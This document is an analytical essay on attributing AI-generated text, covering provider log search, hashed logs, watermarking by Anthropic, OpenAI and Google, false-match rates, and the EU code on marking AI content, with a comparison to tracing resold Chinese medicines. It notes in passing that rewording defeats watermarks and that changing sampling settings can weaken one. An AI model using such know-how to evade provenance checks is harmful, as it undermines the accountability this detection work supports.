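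In China, the main target is the resale of medicines that insurance has already paid for. *伪造全套票据“洗白”药品 总台曝光回流药黑色产业链* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster 央视新闻, gives the example of a box with a cost price of 70 yuan that sells for 100. An insured patient pays 20 yuan and the insurer pays the rest. A dealer buys the box from the patient for 30 yuan and sells it for 60, so the patient makes 10 yuan, the dealer makes 30 and the buyer saves 10 on the cost price. If a pharmacy then bills the insurer again on the same terms, the insurer will have paid 160 yuan for one box. Industry experts estimate that this trade is worth nearly 100 billion yuan a year. It resembles the American trade in HIV medicine, except that the Chinese insurer can see the second sale.

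In January 2026 the insurer's system flagged a box of Yunnan Baiyao, a common traditional medicine. Insurance had paid for it at a Beijing hospital, and the code on the box had since appeared in a village clinic in Chongqing, about 2,000 kilometres away. Police have arrested 11 suspects in a case involving over 2 million yuan.

A second case shows how investigators get from a code to a person. The insurer gave officials in Yibin, in Sichuan, the names of 18 people it suspected of reselling medicines. Kidney patients normally use one clinic, but one suspect had collected the same dialysis drugs from two hospitals about two hours apart. Officials compared the payment times with hospital video and followed money and parcels to a warehouse. Many boxes there had damaged packaging or altered codes, but officials still traced more than 11,000 of them to over 150 medical institutions in 25 provinces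 and regions. 杨, 郑 and colleagues (2026), in *涉案金额超4000万！超量开药引出跨省回流药大案*, value the trade at over 40 million yuan.

The codes gave officials a useful start, but officials needed the insurance claims, which name the patient, and the video, which shows who collected the drugs. Linking the codes to the claims also gives the state a record of who received which medicine. This reduces patients' privacy even when it helps catch criminals, and it makes access to the database more sensitive than access to a list of box numbers.

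The insurer's screening produced more than 1.8 million leads on resold medicines in 2025 and just over 100,000 in 2026, according to the September report. Resale probably did decline somewhat, but the 2026 count covers less than a full year. The screening also finds a resold box only if somebody bills insurance for it, so the number of leads falls when sellers avoid the insurer, even if the trade continues. Dealers know this, and one supplier reminded a Chongqing pharmacy that he had told it not to claim for his goods. The insurer's officials said that resale had moved to the internet and to customers who pay for themselves.

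Some sellers scan the code of a product they aren't selling. zgm.cn (2025) warns buyers that a dishonest shop may scan a medicine's code while handing over rice or shampoo, and later need another box's code to sell the medicine. 环球网's *护肤品变“医保药”、医保购药转手卖 多家药店被查* reports on inspections in 2026 that found a pharmacy billing insurance by scanning a screenshot. At another pharmacy, which had billed toilet water as medicine, someone cut the network line during the inspection. Payment gives people a strong reason to scan a code, but does not ensure that the code matches what the customer takes home.

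The new system also leaves more room for competing operators than the 2016 system did. The insurer holds the claims data, while drug makers use three types of code (彭, 2025, *打击回流药!定点医药机构采集药品追溯码已破千亿条*). The most common is the 20-digit barcode of Mashang Fangxin, a platform run by Ali Health. By December 2025, pharmacies and medical institutions had submitted 101.5 billion codes, compared with 44.1 billion from producers and distributors. These totals may count the same code more than once. The insurer can spot a second claim for a code without the manufacturer's data, but it needs that data to tell whether the manufacturer ever issued the code.

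## Searching a provider's log for a suspect text

Chinese officials could trace a resold box by its code, but a provider tracing AI-written text has to search the content of its generation log. *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a Brookings policy guide, lists this kind of search among the four most prominent ways to detect AI-generated content.

Aaronson discussed this idea before the experiments on it, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* (November 2022), when he was designing a watermark for OpenAI. He asked why the company needed a watermark if it could store every output and look texts up later. He thought a database might even be necessary in serious cases involving law enforcement, but he saw two problems. A search could reveal how other people had been using the model. It would also struggle to distinguish text that only this model had written from text that is merely very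 probable, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

### From a suspect text to the nearest entry

A log search has five steps, and the first two happen long before anyone asks about a text:

1. The provider stores each output in the log, with the time and the account.
2. Software converts the output into a form that it can compare quickly. This may be a keyword index, in which rare words count for more than common ones. It may also be an embedding, a list of several hundred or more numbers that a language model calculates from the text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
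3. When someone submits a suspect text, the software converts it in the same way.
4. The software compares the result with the stored entries and picks the nearest one.
5. If the similarity is above a threshold, the provider treats the entry as a match.

With embeddings, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as arrows in space. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, write the score of a suspect text as

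score = max over i of (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

where y′ is the embedding of the suspect text and yᵢ is the embedding of the i-th stored output. An exact copy scores 1. With the embedding model they used, random pairs of paragraphs from the same book scored 0.09, while two translators' versions of the same paragraph scored 0.76 on average. A threshold somewhere between those figures would catch many reworded texts. Lowering it catches more of them but also lets in more texts that merely resemble a stored output.

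The software always finds a nearest entry, even if the provider's model never wrote the text. *DistDNA* (2026), which presents a way to identify models from their answers to test questions, similarly warns that false attribution is a particular danger when the true source is missing from the collection. It recommends having supporting documents and a way to contest the result before anyone acts on a match. The same precautions make sense for log search, where the true source may be another provider's model, an open-weight model or a person.

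### The 2023 experiment

Krishna and colleagues turned the database idea into a method and tested it. They focused mainly on rewording, which weakens most ways of detecting AI text, and built a program that rewords whole paragraphs.

A small test used a database of 3,000 answers from one model, each about 300 tokens long. The threshold was set so that 1% of human-written answers to the same questions would count as matches. The search found every unaltered answer, because the database held an identical copy. It also found 97.8% of the most heavily reworded answers, while a watermark detector caught 55.8%.

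The larger test used two databases of 15 million outputs each. A model trained on books had generated one, and a model trained on Wikipedia articles had generated the other. The researchers then reworded 2,000 outputs and searched for them, again with a false positive rate of 1%:

| Style of text | Reworded texts found, 1 million outputs stored | Reworded texts found, 15 million stored |
|---|---|---|
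| Books | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Wikipedia articles | 90.0% | 80.4% |

Articles about similar subjects share names, dates and stock phrases, which may be why the Wikipedia figures are lower and fall faster.

The length of the suspect text affected the search's success more than any other factor tested. With 2 million stored outputs, the search found fewer than 25% of reworded texts when given only 20 tokens, about one sentence. The rate rose quickly with length and began to level off at 50 tokens, a short paragraph.

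In a pool of 9,000 outputs from three models, keyword search found 95.2% of the reworded answers from one model, while embedding search found 75.4%. Rewording probably leaves most names and technical terms unchanged, and a keyword index gives these rare words the most weight.

The researchers thought the experiment's 1% false positive rate was probably too high for real use. They also said that only a provider could run a test on a billion outputs, because buying that many would cost about $1 million and take a long time. A survey from the same year, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), adds that a failed match is hard to interpret. The rewording may have changed the meaning so much that it is a different text, or the software may have missed a text that still has the same meaning.

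Later work has not replaced these results. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (2026), a paper on a competition to detect AI text, still mentions storing API outputs as an effective defence against rewording.

### Searching a log without storing the text

A provider could partly meet Aaronson's privacy objection by logging a cryptographic hash of each output instead of the text itself. A hash is a short code that changes completely if one letter of the text changes. A log of hashes can therefore confirm an exact copy of a whole output, but it can't match two paragraphs copied from a five-paragraph reply. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) makes the same point about records on a blockchain, where content loses its provenance if someone modifies it until it no longer matches its record.

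Brimhall, Weller and colleagues, in *A Waterlog for Detecting and Tracing Synthetic Text from Large Language Models*, use a hash that gives similar texts similar values. They calculate embeddings for a text and compare them with 1,024 random directions. For each direction, the hash has a 1 if the embedding points towards it and a 0 if it points away. If two embeddings are 18 degrees apart, a tenth of a half-turn, their hashes will differ in about a tenth of the bits, or 102 of 1,024. The hashes of unrelated texts, whose embeddings are roughly 90 degrees apart, will differ in about half.

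Each log entry also contains the sealed prompt and user ID. The provider can open the seal for an investigator later but cannot change what is inside. The log only allows additions, and outsiders can check that nobody has removed an entry, so a provider could not delete the record of a harmful output without being noticed. In four tests at a false positive rate of 1%, the system found between 88% and 97% of reworded texts, compared with 64% to 71% for a watermark. The tests used GPT-2 and OPT-13B, which are far weaker than current models.

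Hashing gives less privacy than it seems to. Brimhall and colleagues reconstructed text from its embeddings with high accuracy, and they expect the hashes to leak information too. They consider this acceptable because the user's ID stays sealed. That seems too relaxed, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and disputes, and a reply may repeat the user's name. A provider should protect a hashed log almost as carefully as the text itself.

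Hashes also make matches harder to check. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report mainly about images and video, recommends that people review possible matches by hand, because unrelated files can have the same hash. It notes that manual review can raise storage costs significantly, since reviewers need something to look at. For text, they need the output itself, which the provider was using hashes to avoid storing.

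If the provider has the key to an encrypted log, it can decrypt the log and search it as usual, so encryption protects the log only from outsiders. If only the customer has the key, the provider cannot search the log, and an investigator has to go to the customer.

### The complete ledger as an ideal

How accurate could attribution be if a provider kept everything? Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, answer this by imagining a ledger, a complete record of every prompt and response in the order they occurred. Writing x for a prompt and u for the response, the ledger is

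Π = ((x₁, u₁), (x₂, u₂), (x₃, u₃), …)

In the simplest version, a text is attributable to the provider if it appears word for word in a logged response and a selection rule accepts it. A looser version also accepts texts that differ from such a passage in at most a set number of places.

The selection rule is needed because a text can appear in the log without having originated with the model. Anyone can tell a chatbot to copy a passage, such as the page of *The Hobbit* in Song and Shahabi's example, and without the rule the provider would seem to be the source of Tolkien's writing. Someone could also plant a rival's speech in the log and then request a search, much as a falsifier can copy a genuine serial number onto a fake pack.

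Song and Shahabi therefore require that a text chosen before the ledger begins have a negligible chance of becoming attributable, even if someone tries to plant it. To meet this requirement, the rule should rarely accept a passage that the model was very likely to produce from that prompt. Such a rule would exclude copied pages, common phrases and Aaronson's list of primes.

Song and Shahabi consider a real ledger unsuitable for practical use, for three reasons:

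- **Liability.** If transcripts leak, the provider may be liable for exposing private data. Storing them also creates work under laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).
- **Service design.** Some providers sell zero data retention as a privacy feature.
- **Overhead.** If the public were able to check texts, the provider would have to update and share the ledger constantly and consult all of it for every query.

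Watermarks have been proposed as a substitute for searching the log. The provider chooses one key at the start, and the detector uses that key instead of the log. An ideal watermark would give the same answer as a log search except with negligible probability, and no user could distinguish the watermarked model from the original. One existing construction meets this standard, but only for a toy model that outputs 0s and 1s with equal probability. For real language models, the log search remains a standard to measure watermarks against.

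Brimhall and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. A typical watermark shows only that a provider's model wrote the text, so an investigator who wants the user or the prompt will still need a database. They ask why a provider that has to keep one anyway should add a watermark. Their argument is stronger where investigators need the account, and Song and Shahabi's is stronger where the provider's name is enough. If a provider uses both, the watermark is the only evidence left once the log entry is deleted at the end of the retention period, and it identifies the provider but not the account.

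Krishna and colleagues argued that detecting AI text could justify temporarily overriding a user's GDPR deletion request, though this is computer scientists' reading of the law. Song and Shahabi treat the GDPR as a reason to avoid the database.

### A year of outputs and a million searches

Storage is cheap enough that its cost is unlikely to determine whether a provider keeps a searchable log. In 2023 Krishna and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT's outputs took up 5 terabytes a month, assuming 2 billion visits a month and 500 tokens a visit. That works out to 5 bytes a token.

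Suppose that a large provider now generates 2 billion replies every day, also with 500 tokens each, and keeps them for a year. The log would contain 730 billion replies. Its size depends on what the provider stores:

| What the provider stores | Size per reply | Size of a year's log |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | 2,500 bytes | 1,825 terabytes |
| Embedding of 768 numbers | 3,072 bytes | 2,243 terabytes |
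| 1,024-bit hash | 128 bytes | 93 terabytes |

An embedding of this size takes up more space than the text it summarises. If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping the full text would cost $36,500 a month. Prompts, backups and the long outputs of software agents might multiply that by ten, but it would still be a minor expense for a company serving 2 billion replies a day.

Searching takes more work. Krishna and colleagues searched 15 million outputs in one second on a computer comparable to a laptop. At that speed, searching 730 billion would take about 13.5 hours. An investigator who knows which week the text was written would need to search only 14 billion replies, which would take 16 minutes. A provider can also divide the work among thousands of machines or use an index that skips most entries, as web search engines do.

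False matches are the real difficulty. Suppose investigators submit a million texts that did not come from this provider:

| False positive rate per search | False matches in a million searches |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 |

Each false match could expose an uninvolved customer's conversation to a reviewer and perhaps to the police. If only a few of the submitted texts came from the provider, most matches at the 1% rate would be false, as with the alerts in European pharmacies.

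The lower rate is much harder to achieve in a log of this size. One search compares the suspect text with N stored replies. If each comparison has an independent chance p of a false match, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≈ N × p

when N × p is small. With 730 billion replies, a rate of 1% per search allows about 1.4 false matches in every 100 trillion comparisons. A rate of 0.001% allows 1.4 in every 100 quadrillion. Replies on the same topic are not independent, so these figures show only the scale of the problem.

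*Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark for images, audio and video, shows that short codes fail at much smaller scales. Two kinds of 64-bit image code could not reach a rate of one false match in 100 million comparisons, because too many unrelated images would match even if the software accepted only identical codes. Longer descriptions did better. When the researchers set thresholds for a 1% false-match rate per search, new, unregistered images matched at rates of 0.2% to 1.3%. A provider can therefore set a threshold that works fairly well on new material if it tests that threshold on a log as large as its own.

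Nobody yet knows how many reworded texts a search would find in a real log. The log in this example is about 49,000 times as large as the database of 15 million outputs in the 2023 test. In that test, a fifteenfold increase in the database lowered the share of reworded texts found by 1 percentage point for books and 9.6 points for Wikipedia articles. Reaching the size of this log would take about four more fifteenfold increases. If each lowered the share by the same amount, the search would find about 93% of reworded book passages but only 42% of reworded articles. These figures are guesses based on two database sizes, and they still assume a false positive rate of 1%.

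To measure a false match rate of 0.001%, a tester would need several hundred thousand human-written texts, since 100,000 would produce only one false match on average. The main comparison in 2023 used about 3,000 texts per task.

Watermarks have an advantage here because the detector can calculate the chance of a false positive from the text and the key, regardless of the log's size. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a detector that caught 99.4% of 200-token watermarked texts at a nominal false positive rate of 0.001%. The system can also check a text without revealing it to the provider, which log search does not ordinarily do. But rewording substantially weakened every watermark tested in the paper, so watermarks suit texts that people have left mostly intact. Log search probably finds more of the reworded texts, but with more false matches.

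### Texts that match too much or too little

For some texts, the search identifies the right provider but the wrong account. If 300 students ask a chatbot the same exam question, the log will contain 300 similar answers, and the closest one may belong to the wrong student. The 2026 image benchmark tests for a similar error, in which a second photograph of a product matches the record of the first. A provider that wants to name an account should therefore look at every entry above the threshold. If several accounts are almost equally close, the search has reduced the number of possible accounts but has not identified the right one.

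Factual answers and famous texts cause similar problems. If a model has reproduced the Gettysburg Address, the search will flag Lincoln's own words as AI output. Krishna and colleagues suggest also searching the model's training data, since the model probably memorised any text that appears in both the data and the log. They expect detection to be hard or impossible when only a few outputs are possible, such as when translating a single sentence.

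Translating a whole reply causes the opposite problem. An English reply and its French version share few words beyond names and numbers, so a keyword index will probably miss the match. Embeddings that work across languages could find it, but the 2023 tests did not cover this.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain, a feed that generates new, deliberately flawed documents on request. The researchers wanted to know whether the documents had spread, so they looked for distinctive strings to search for on the public web and in code indexes. Each flaw they confirmed by hand, including an invented error type called JSONRPCErrorError, appeared in only one document. The strings that recurred were licence text, standard library code and real names, which also appear in ordinary software.

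The researchers concluded that tracing by such strings was infeasible. An invented name that appears once in 2,000 documents is useless for finding other copies on the web, but in a provider's log it could lead to a single entry. A provider searching its log for code should therefore give much more weight to odd names, unusual mistakes and comments than to boilerplate.

If no entry matches, the style of a text may still suggest where it came from. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes classifiers that can distinguish the GPT, Claude and Gemini families by their choice of words, reportedly even after rewriting and translation. The results depend on the prompt and the model's settings, so the classifiers are more useful for deciding whose log to search first than for proving who generated a text.

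### What a match proves

In a favourable case, a provider finds a 400-token log entry that is almost identical to a threatening letter and that its model generated two days before the letter arrived. This is strong evidence that the model wrote those words in response to a request from the account linked to the entry. The date matters because, if the model had generated the entry after the letter became public, someone might have pasted the letter into a chat and asked for a copy. Brimhall and colleagues rely on the same date check against people who try to make a human's text look synthetic.

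The match does not show who sent the letter. The user may have shared the reply with a colleague or posted it on a forum where a stranger copied it.

A match in the log also does not show that the account holder typed the prompt. Ansari notes that proposals for identity checks on users of computing power were meant for large customers with long-running jobs, while requests to a model are small, very numerous and often come from software. A program may have sent the prompt and forwarded the reply before any person read it. If so, the investigator needs to know who set up the program and what they told it to do.

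Even a match may leave the authorship unclear. Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, observes that a passage can be AI-edited but human-authored. If a user wrote the letter and asked the model only to correct the spelling, the log will contain the corrected version as an output, and it will match perfectly. The stored prompt would settle the question, so a log that contains only outputs is much weaker evidence. Prompts can also change how serious the matter looks, since they may show that the user asked for a sample threat for a novel or staff training.

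Forensic experts cannot easily fill these gaps by comparing writing styles. The review *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) finds that such methods perform worse on texts that are short or partly written by AI. It advises experts to treat AI involvement as a competing hypothesis and to report their uncertainty.

Later editing can matter just as much. Suppose the account holder asked for a firm reminder about an unpaid debt, and the letter that arrived has an extra sentence threatening the debtor's children. The letter would still match the logged output overall. A reviewer comparing the two line by line would see that the model did not write the threat, but not whether the account holder or somebody else added it.

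## The EU code on AI-generated content: optional logs and lookup across providers

An investigator can search a log only after learning whose log to search. The most directly relevant EU rules are in a voluntary code that independent experts wrote for companies subject to Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format so that others can detect that the content is AI-generated. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The law does not say how to meet these requirements, so the code does. It requires marks and detectors that can read them, but leaves generation logs optional.

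### Three dates and 266 signatories

The experts began work in November 2025 and received 187 written submissions before their first draft. The final version came out in June 2026, and OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) welcomed it on June 11. Companies then had less than two months before the first of three dates:

- **August 2, 2026.** The marking duty began for AI systems launched from that day on.
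- **December 2, 2026.** The duty reached systems that were already on the EU market. They owed their four extra months to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, as Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, explains.
- **February 2, 2027.** Signatories must have made their watermark detectors interoperable. This date comes from the code, so it binds only companies that signed.

Text that a system generated before its provider added marking will stay unmarked, because nobody can mark copies already in circulation. American drug records have a similar gap for the years when companies could still trade without recording serial numbers.

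About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission's list (2026) had 266 signatories by November 18. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 signed the section on labelling published content, so 56 signed both. The signatories of the provider section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also an airline and the provincial council of Barcelona, so not all 103 are companies that build models. Amazon, the Chinese developer DeepSeek and the image company Midjourney are not on the list. The AI Act still applies to non-signatories that serve the EU market, but they must show compliance in some other way.

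### What the logging clause allows

In the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, "will" marks measures that signatories must take, "encouraged" marks those that are voluntary but recommended, and "may" marks those that are simply voluntary. The logging clause uses "may", so logging is voluntary.

For images, audio, video and document files, signatories must use both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough, and very short text needs no mark. Providers may also add logging, which the code suggests for text, or fingerprinting, which it suggests for audio and images. Fingerprinting means storing a compact description of an image or sound.

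A provider that does this has to accept several conditions:

- The log may contain only outputs.
- The provider cannot rely on the log alone to comply with the law.
- Users, and companies that build on the system, can read the logging policy. They also control what the provider logs, how it stores the data, who has access and how long it keeps the entries.
- The provider must delete entries immediately once they have served their purpose.
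- Logging must respect data protection law, media freedom and the confidentiality of journalists' sources.

The clause ends by ruling out any general commitment to log, monitor or keep prompts.

A log like this can help show that a provider's system generated a text. It is much less useful for finding the person behind the text, and without the prompt a reviewer cannot see what the user asked for. Users can also turn logging off, and someone planning to send threats has good reason to do so. Drug laws do not give the buyer of a pack a similar choice about whether its serial number stays in the database.

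On the most natural reading, these conditions apply only to logs that a provider keeps to recognise its own outputs. Providers also keep abuse-monitoring logs under their own policies and data protection law, and these logs often include prompts and account details. An investigator trying to find the account behind an output would therefore probably learn more from them than from a log built to follow the code.

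### From "where necessary" to "may"

The clause was stricter in the European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, from December 2025. Under that draft, signatories "will establish and maintain" fingerprinting or logging facilities where necessary to make up for deficiencies in the marks. The draft defined logging as recording and indexing content, usually text, verbatim.

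That condition would have been hard for a chatbot provider to avoid. Editing weakens text watermarks, so most providers could hardly have claimed their marks had no deficiencies. The clause also set no limits related to privacy, retention or prompts.

The second draft, in March 2026, made logging explicitly optional, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video and technology, said in its comments that the draft also added privacy language to the clause. The final version kept logging optional and contains the detailed conditions above.

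The experts also dropped another measure for plain text, a first-draft requirement that providers offer a signed certificate confirming that a passage came from a particular AI system. This was the closest thing in the code to the serial number on a drug carton. It would have helped people prove that they had used AI, but the certificate would have been a separate file from the text, so it would not have stopped anyone from hiding their use of AI.

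### Privacy against detection

WITNESS was writing about signed metadata, but much of its reasoning also applies to logs. It did not think the GDPR was enough protection, because companies disagree about what counts as personal data in metadata and, without explicit guidance, each would follow its own practice. It also warned that countries with no equivalent of the GDPR might copy the code and its gaps. WITNESS wanted a distinction between data about tools, models and operations, which providers should have to record, and data that can be traced to individuals, which they should protect by default.

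The final logging clause draws a roughly similar line by admitting outputs and leaving out prompts, although replies can contain private details too.

For the code, the legal objection to compulsory logs seems stronger to me than the privacy one. Article 50(2) requires that people can detect AI content as artificial. It does not require providers to find out who asked for it, so a duty to keep logs for that purpose would have gone beyond the law the code is meant to implement. Compulsory logs might also have been a real burden for the small, recent companies that made up about half of the signatories in July.

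The argument for stronger logging is that watermarks work poorly on ordinary text. In October 2026, OpenAI published test results for its watermark, with the false positive rate set at 1%. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. The rate was much lower for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. When a quarter of the words were changed, the rate was 17%.

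Log search copes much better with rewording than watermarks do, judging by Krishna and colleagues' experiment, although it used different texts and kinds of rewording. The code says that watermarks may be less reliable for free-form text, but it does not even recommend log search, which would best make up for this weakness.

However, a compulsory log would probably have ended zero data retention for customers such as hospitals and law firms, which have good reasons to want it. Many other customers' outputs already stay in abuse-monitoring logs for some weeks, so the extra evidence would have come mainly from the customers with the strongest claim to confidentiality and from small providers that keep no logs now. Making the log optional was therefore defensible for a code about informing the public, even if it leaves investigators dependent on each company's retention policy.

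### Four routes to the right detector

For signed metadata, interoperability is largely a solved problem. Most large providers use the C2PA standard (from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), and any tool that supports it can read the record in a file. A watermark detector, by contrast, normally recognises only the marks made with its own key. The code therefore requires signatories to adopt at least one of these by February 2027:

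1. **Query routing.** Providers open their detectors through a common, public access method. Someone else's tool can then send a text to the relevant detectors and interpret the answers.
2. **A signpost.** The content contains a publicly readable mark that shows which provider's detector to use.
3. **A shared detector.** A group of signatories runs one detector for all their outputs, and any other signatory can join.
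4. **An equivalent.** Signatories may use another method that achieves comparable interoperability.

Whichever option signatories choose must not weaken the other watermarks in the content, and it needs safeguards against misuse. Under the narrower first draft, signatories were to work towards shared detectors or put information about the right detector into the output or its metadata.

The first route resembles the American Verification Router Service, except that a copied text has no product code showing which company to query. Unless the text carries a signpost, a router has to query every detector. The code partly accounts for this by requiring routers not to send needless queries when they could read a signpost directly.

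Signposts are probably much easier to put into pictures than into text. A signpost needs seven bits to tell 103 signatories apart, whereas a simple watermark only has to show whether it is present. In text, both rely on the same limited set of word choices, so in a short passage a stronger signpost may mean a weaker watermark. Anyone can read a signpost, so a person who wants to remove it can keep editing until it disappears. Someone might also copy one company's signpost into text from elsewhere and lead investigators to the wrong company.

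A shared detector would avoid both problems, but it would depend on a single operator. Like Ali Health in China, that operator might compete with the companies it served. It would see at least the texts people found suspicious, and one of those may be a blackmail letter that names its victim. Query routing might send that letter to twenty companies.

Under the code, a detection service that requires uploads must treat them as privacy-sensitive and delete them as soon as the check is over. It may keep minimal data, such as traffic logs, for a limited time for security. The code also encourages providers to accept a derivative of the text that does not reveal its meaning, where technically feasible. Users can download a signed result with the time, a hash of the text and an identifier for the detector, which would help an investigator show later what was checked and when.

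### The cost of asking everyone

Suppose an investigator has an unmarked, human-written text and sends it to 20 detectors. Each is wrong about 1% of human texts, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one of them flags the text is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

So about 18% of human-written texts would appear to come from an AI model and would lead investigators to a provider that had nothing to do with them.

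The combined error rate of the 20 detectors depends on how much their mistakes overlap. It would stay at 1% if they all erred on the same texts, and it can never exceed 20%. Detectors with different keys should err on mostly different texts, so 18% is a reasonable estimate, although very repetitive writing might cause several to err at once.

If one of the 20 providers did generate the text, there is still about a 17% chance that at least one of the other 19 will wrongly claim it. The investigator would then have more than one candidate provider, or only wrong ones if the right provider's detector missed its mark.

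The obvious remedy is to make each detector stricter, but it would then miss more genuine marks. The last column below gives estimates of how many, starting from OpenAI's 95% for 400-token passages and assuming the detector's scores follow a normal curve. The estimates are rough because OpenAI has not published figures at these rates.

| Detectors asked | Human texts flagged if each errs on 1% | Error rate each needs for 1% overall | 400-token passages still detected |
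|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 95% |
| 20 | 18% | 0.05% | about 75% |
| 103 | 64% | 0.01% | about 60% |

By the same calculation, detection of unedited 200-token passages falls from 80% to about 45% with 20 detectors. A signpost, or any outside clue about which chatbot the suspect uses, is valuable mainly because it lets the investigator run one detector instead of many, as in the first row.

Even a perfect lookup would miss text from open-weight models that people run on their own machines. The first draft required signatories to train a mark into the weights of such models, though its glossary described the security as limited, since anyone who downloads the model also gets the key in some form. WITNESS urged the experts to keep the measure, warning that private use of these models would otherwise carry no obligation at any point, even for people who spread disinformation on purpose.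 The final code dropped the requirement. Some makers of open-weight models may still add marks, but an investigator who gets 20 negative answers cannot conclude that a person wrote the text.

### Claude's watermark

Anthropic now watermarks the text that its Claude models generate. It uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, in a family of methods that goes back to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains the method with the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "overcast" or "grey".

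If the model gives "overcast" a 60% chance and "grey" 40%, a random number ordinarily settles the choice. With the watermark, the software calculates that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. Over many sentences "overcast" is still chosen about 60% of the time, so the text reads the same. This isn't guaranteed with some other watermarks, which push the model towards favoured words. Anyone with the key can recalculate the numbers and check whether the words fit them more often than chance would explain.

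The watermark cannot be embedded where only one word is right, so it is sparse in factual passages and code. It is also sparse in proofreading, where nearly all the words are the customer's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude just to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature on the text. Anthropic's account suggests that this risk is small for light corrections but real for translations, since Claude chooses every word of a translation.

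The watermark carries no information about the user, their organisation or the chat, and Anthropic says nobody could recover these details from the mark or its key. The detector can only estimate how likely it is that Claude had a part in the text, and it cannot recognise another company's model. The mark is like a drug pack label that gives the manufacturer but no serial number.

Anthropic marks text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit marking by region. According to its help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, it has also added the watermark to many models from before August 2026. For six of these, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes certain settings that control word choice. A developer who knows this could weaken the mark without editing the text.

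### OpenAI's marks and Google's technology

In May 2026 OpenAI began putting SynthID, a watermark from its rival Google DeepMind, into images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, alongside C2PA metadata. It uses both because metadata holds more detail but disappears in a screenshot, while a watermark in the pixels often survives one (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). OpenAI extended the rollout to supported audio by the end of July.

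OpenAI and Google both use SynthID watermarks, but this has not produced a shared lookup. At launch, OpenAI's public checker was limited to content from OpenAI and looked for SynthID marks from its own tools, so someone with a suspicious image would have to check with Google separately. OpenAI said it aimed to support cross-industry efforts towards checking across platforms in the following months, but gave no specific date.

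OpenAI developed its own text watermark, textGrain, and announced in October that it would roll out to eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can turn it on for some models, but it is off by default. A letter written with ChatGPT in New York would therefore have no watermark, while the same letter from a current Claude model would have one. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations, which fits the test results.

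Google has built SynthID into its Gemini models and released the text version as open source, according to InfoQ (2026), a software news site. Meta attaches C2PA metadata to its media. The largest providers therefore use at least two kinds of text watermark between them, and companies that use the same kind still hold separate keys.

### Who may ask

The code generally requires detectors to be free and open to anyone who might come across the content. Text watermark detectors can give misleading results, so a provider may restrict them to verified experts until better methods exist. The provider must still give access to regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups.

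| Provider and content | Mark | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, text | Watermark based on SynthID-Text | Eligible organisations such as regulators, police, media and researchers, plus selected business customers |
| Anthropic, files | C2PA metadata | Anyone |
| OpenAI, text | textGrain | Researchers and expert organisations that OpenAI approves case by case |
| OpenAI, images and audio | C2PA metadata and SynthID | Anyone |

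Neither text detector identifies the user. OpenAI's reports only whether it finds the mark and does not reveal prompts or conversations.

The restrictions have disappointed some supporters of the law. In *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own output*, published on December 2, the day the marking duty began to apply to older systems, Byrne (2026) quoted Aaronson as "gratified" that the law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. There are good reasons to limit access to detectors. A teacher who checked 150 honest essays at a 1% error rate would wrongly suspect one or two students, and open access would let anyone reword a text until the detector stopped finding the mark. But the limits also mean that someone who receives a threatening letter cannot check it and has to persuade the police or a journalist to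 do so.

### No shared search of generation logs

No shared search of providers' generation logs appears to exist. All four of the code's routes concern detectors for marks, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets outsiders search its logs as part of detection. The code would not prevent companies from building a shared search, but its conditions would limit the search to outputs that users had agreed to leave in the logs.

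The risk of false matches is a good reason not to build a lookup across providers' logs. Searching 20 logs, each with a 1% chance of a false match, would produce a false match for 18% of unrelated texts. A false match in a log could expose a customer's conversation, while a wrong answer from a watermark detector only names a company.

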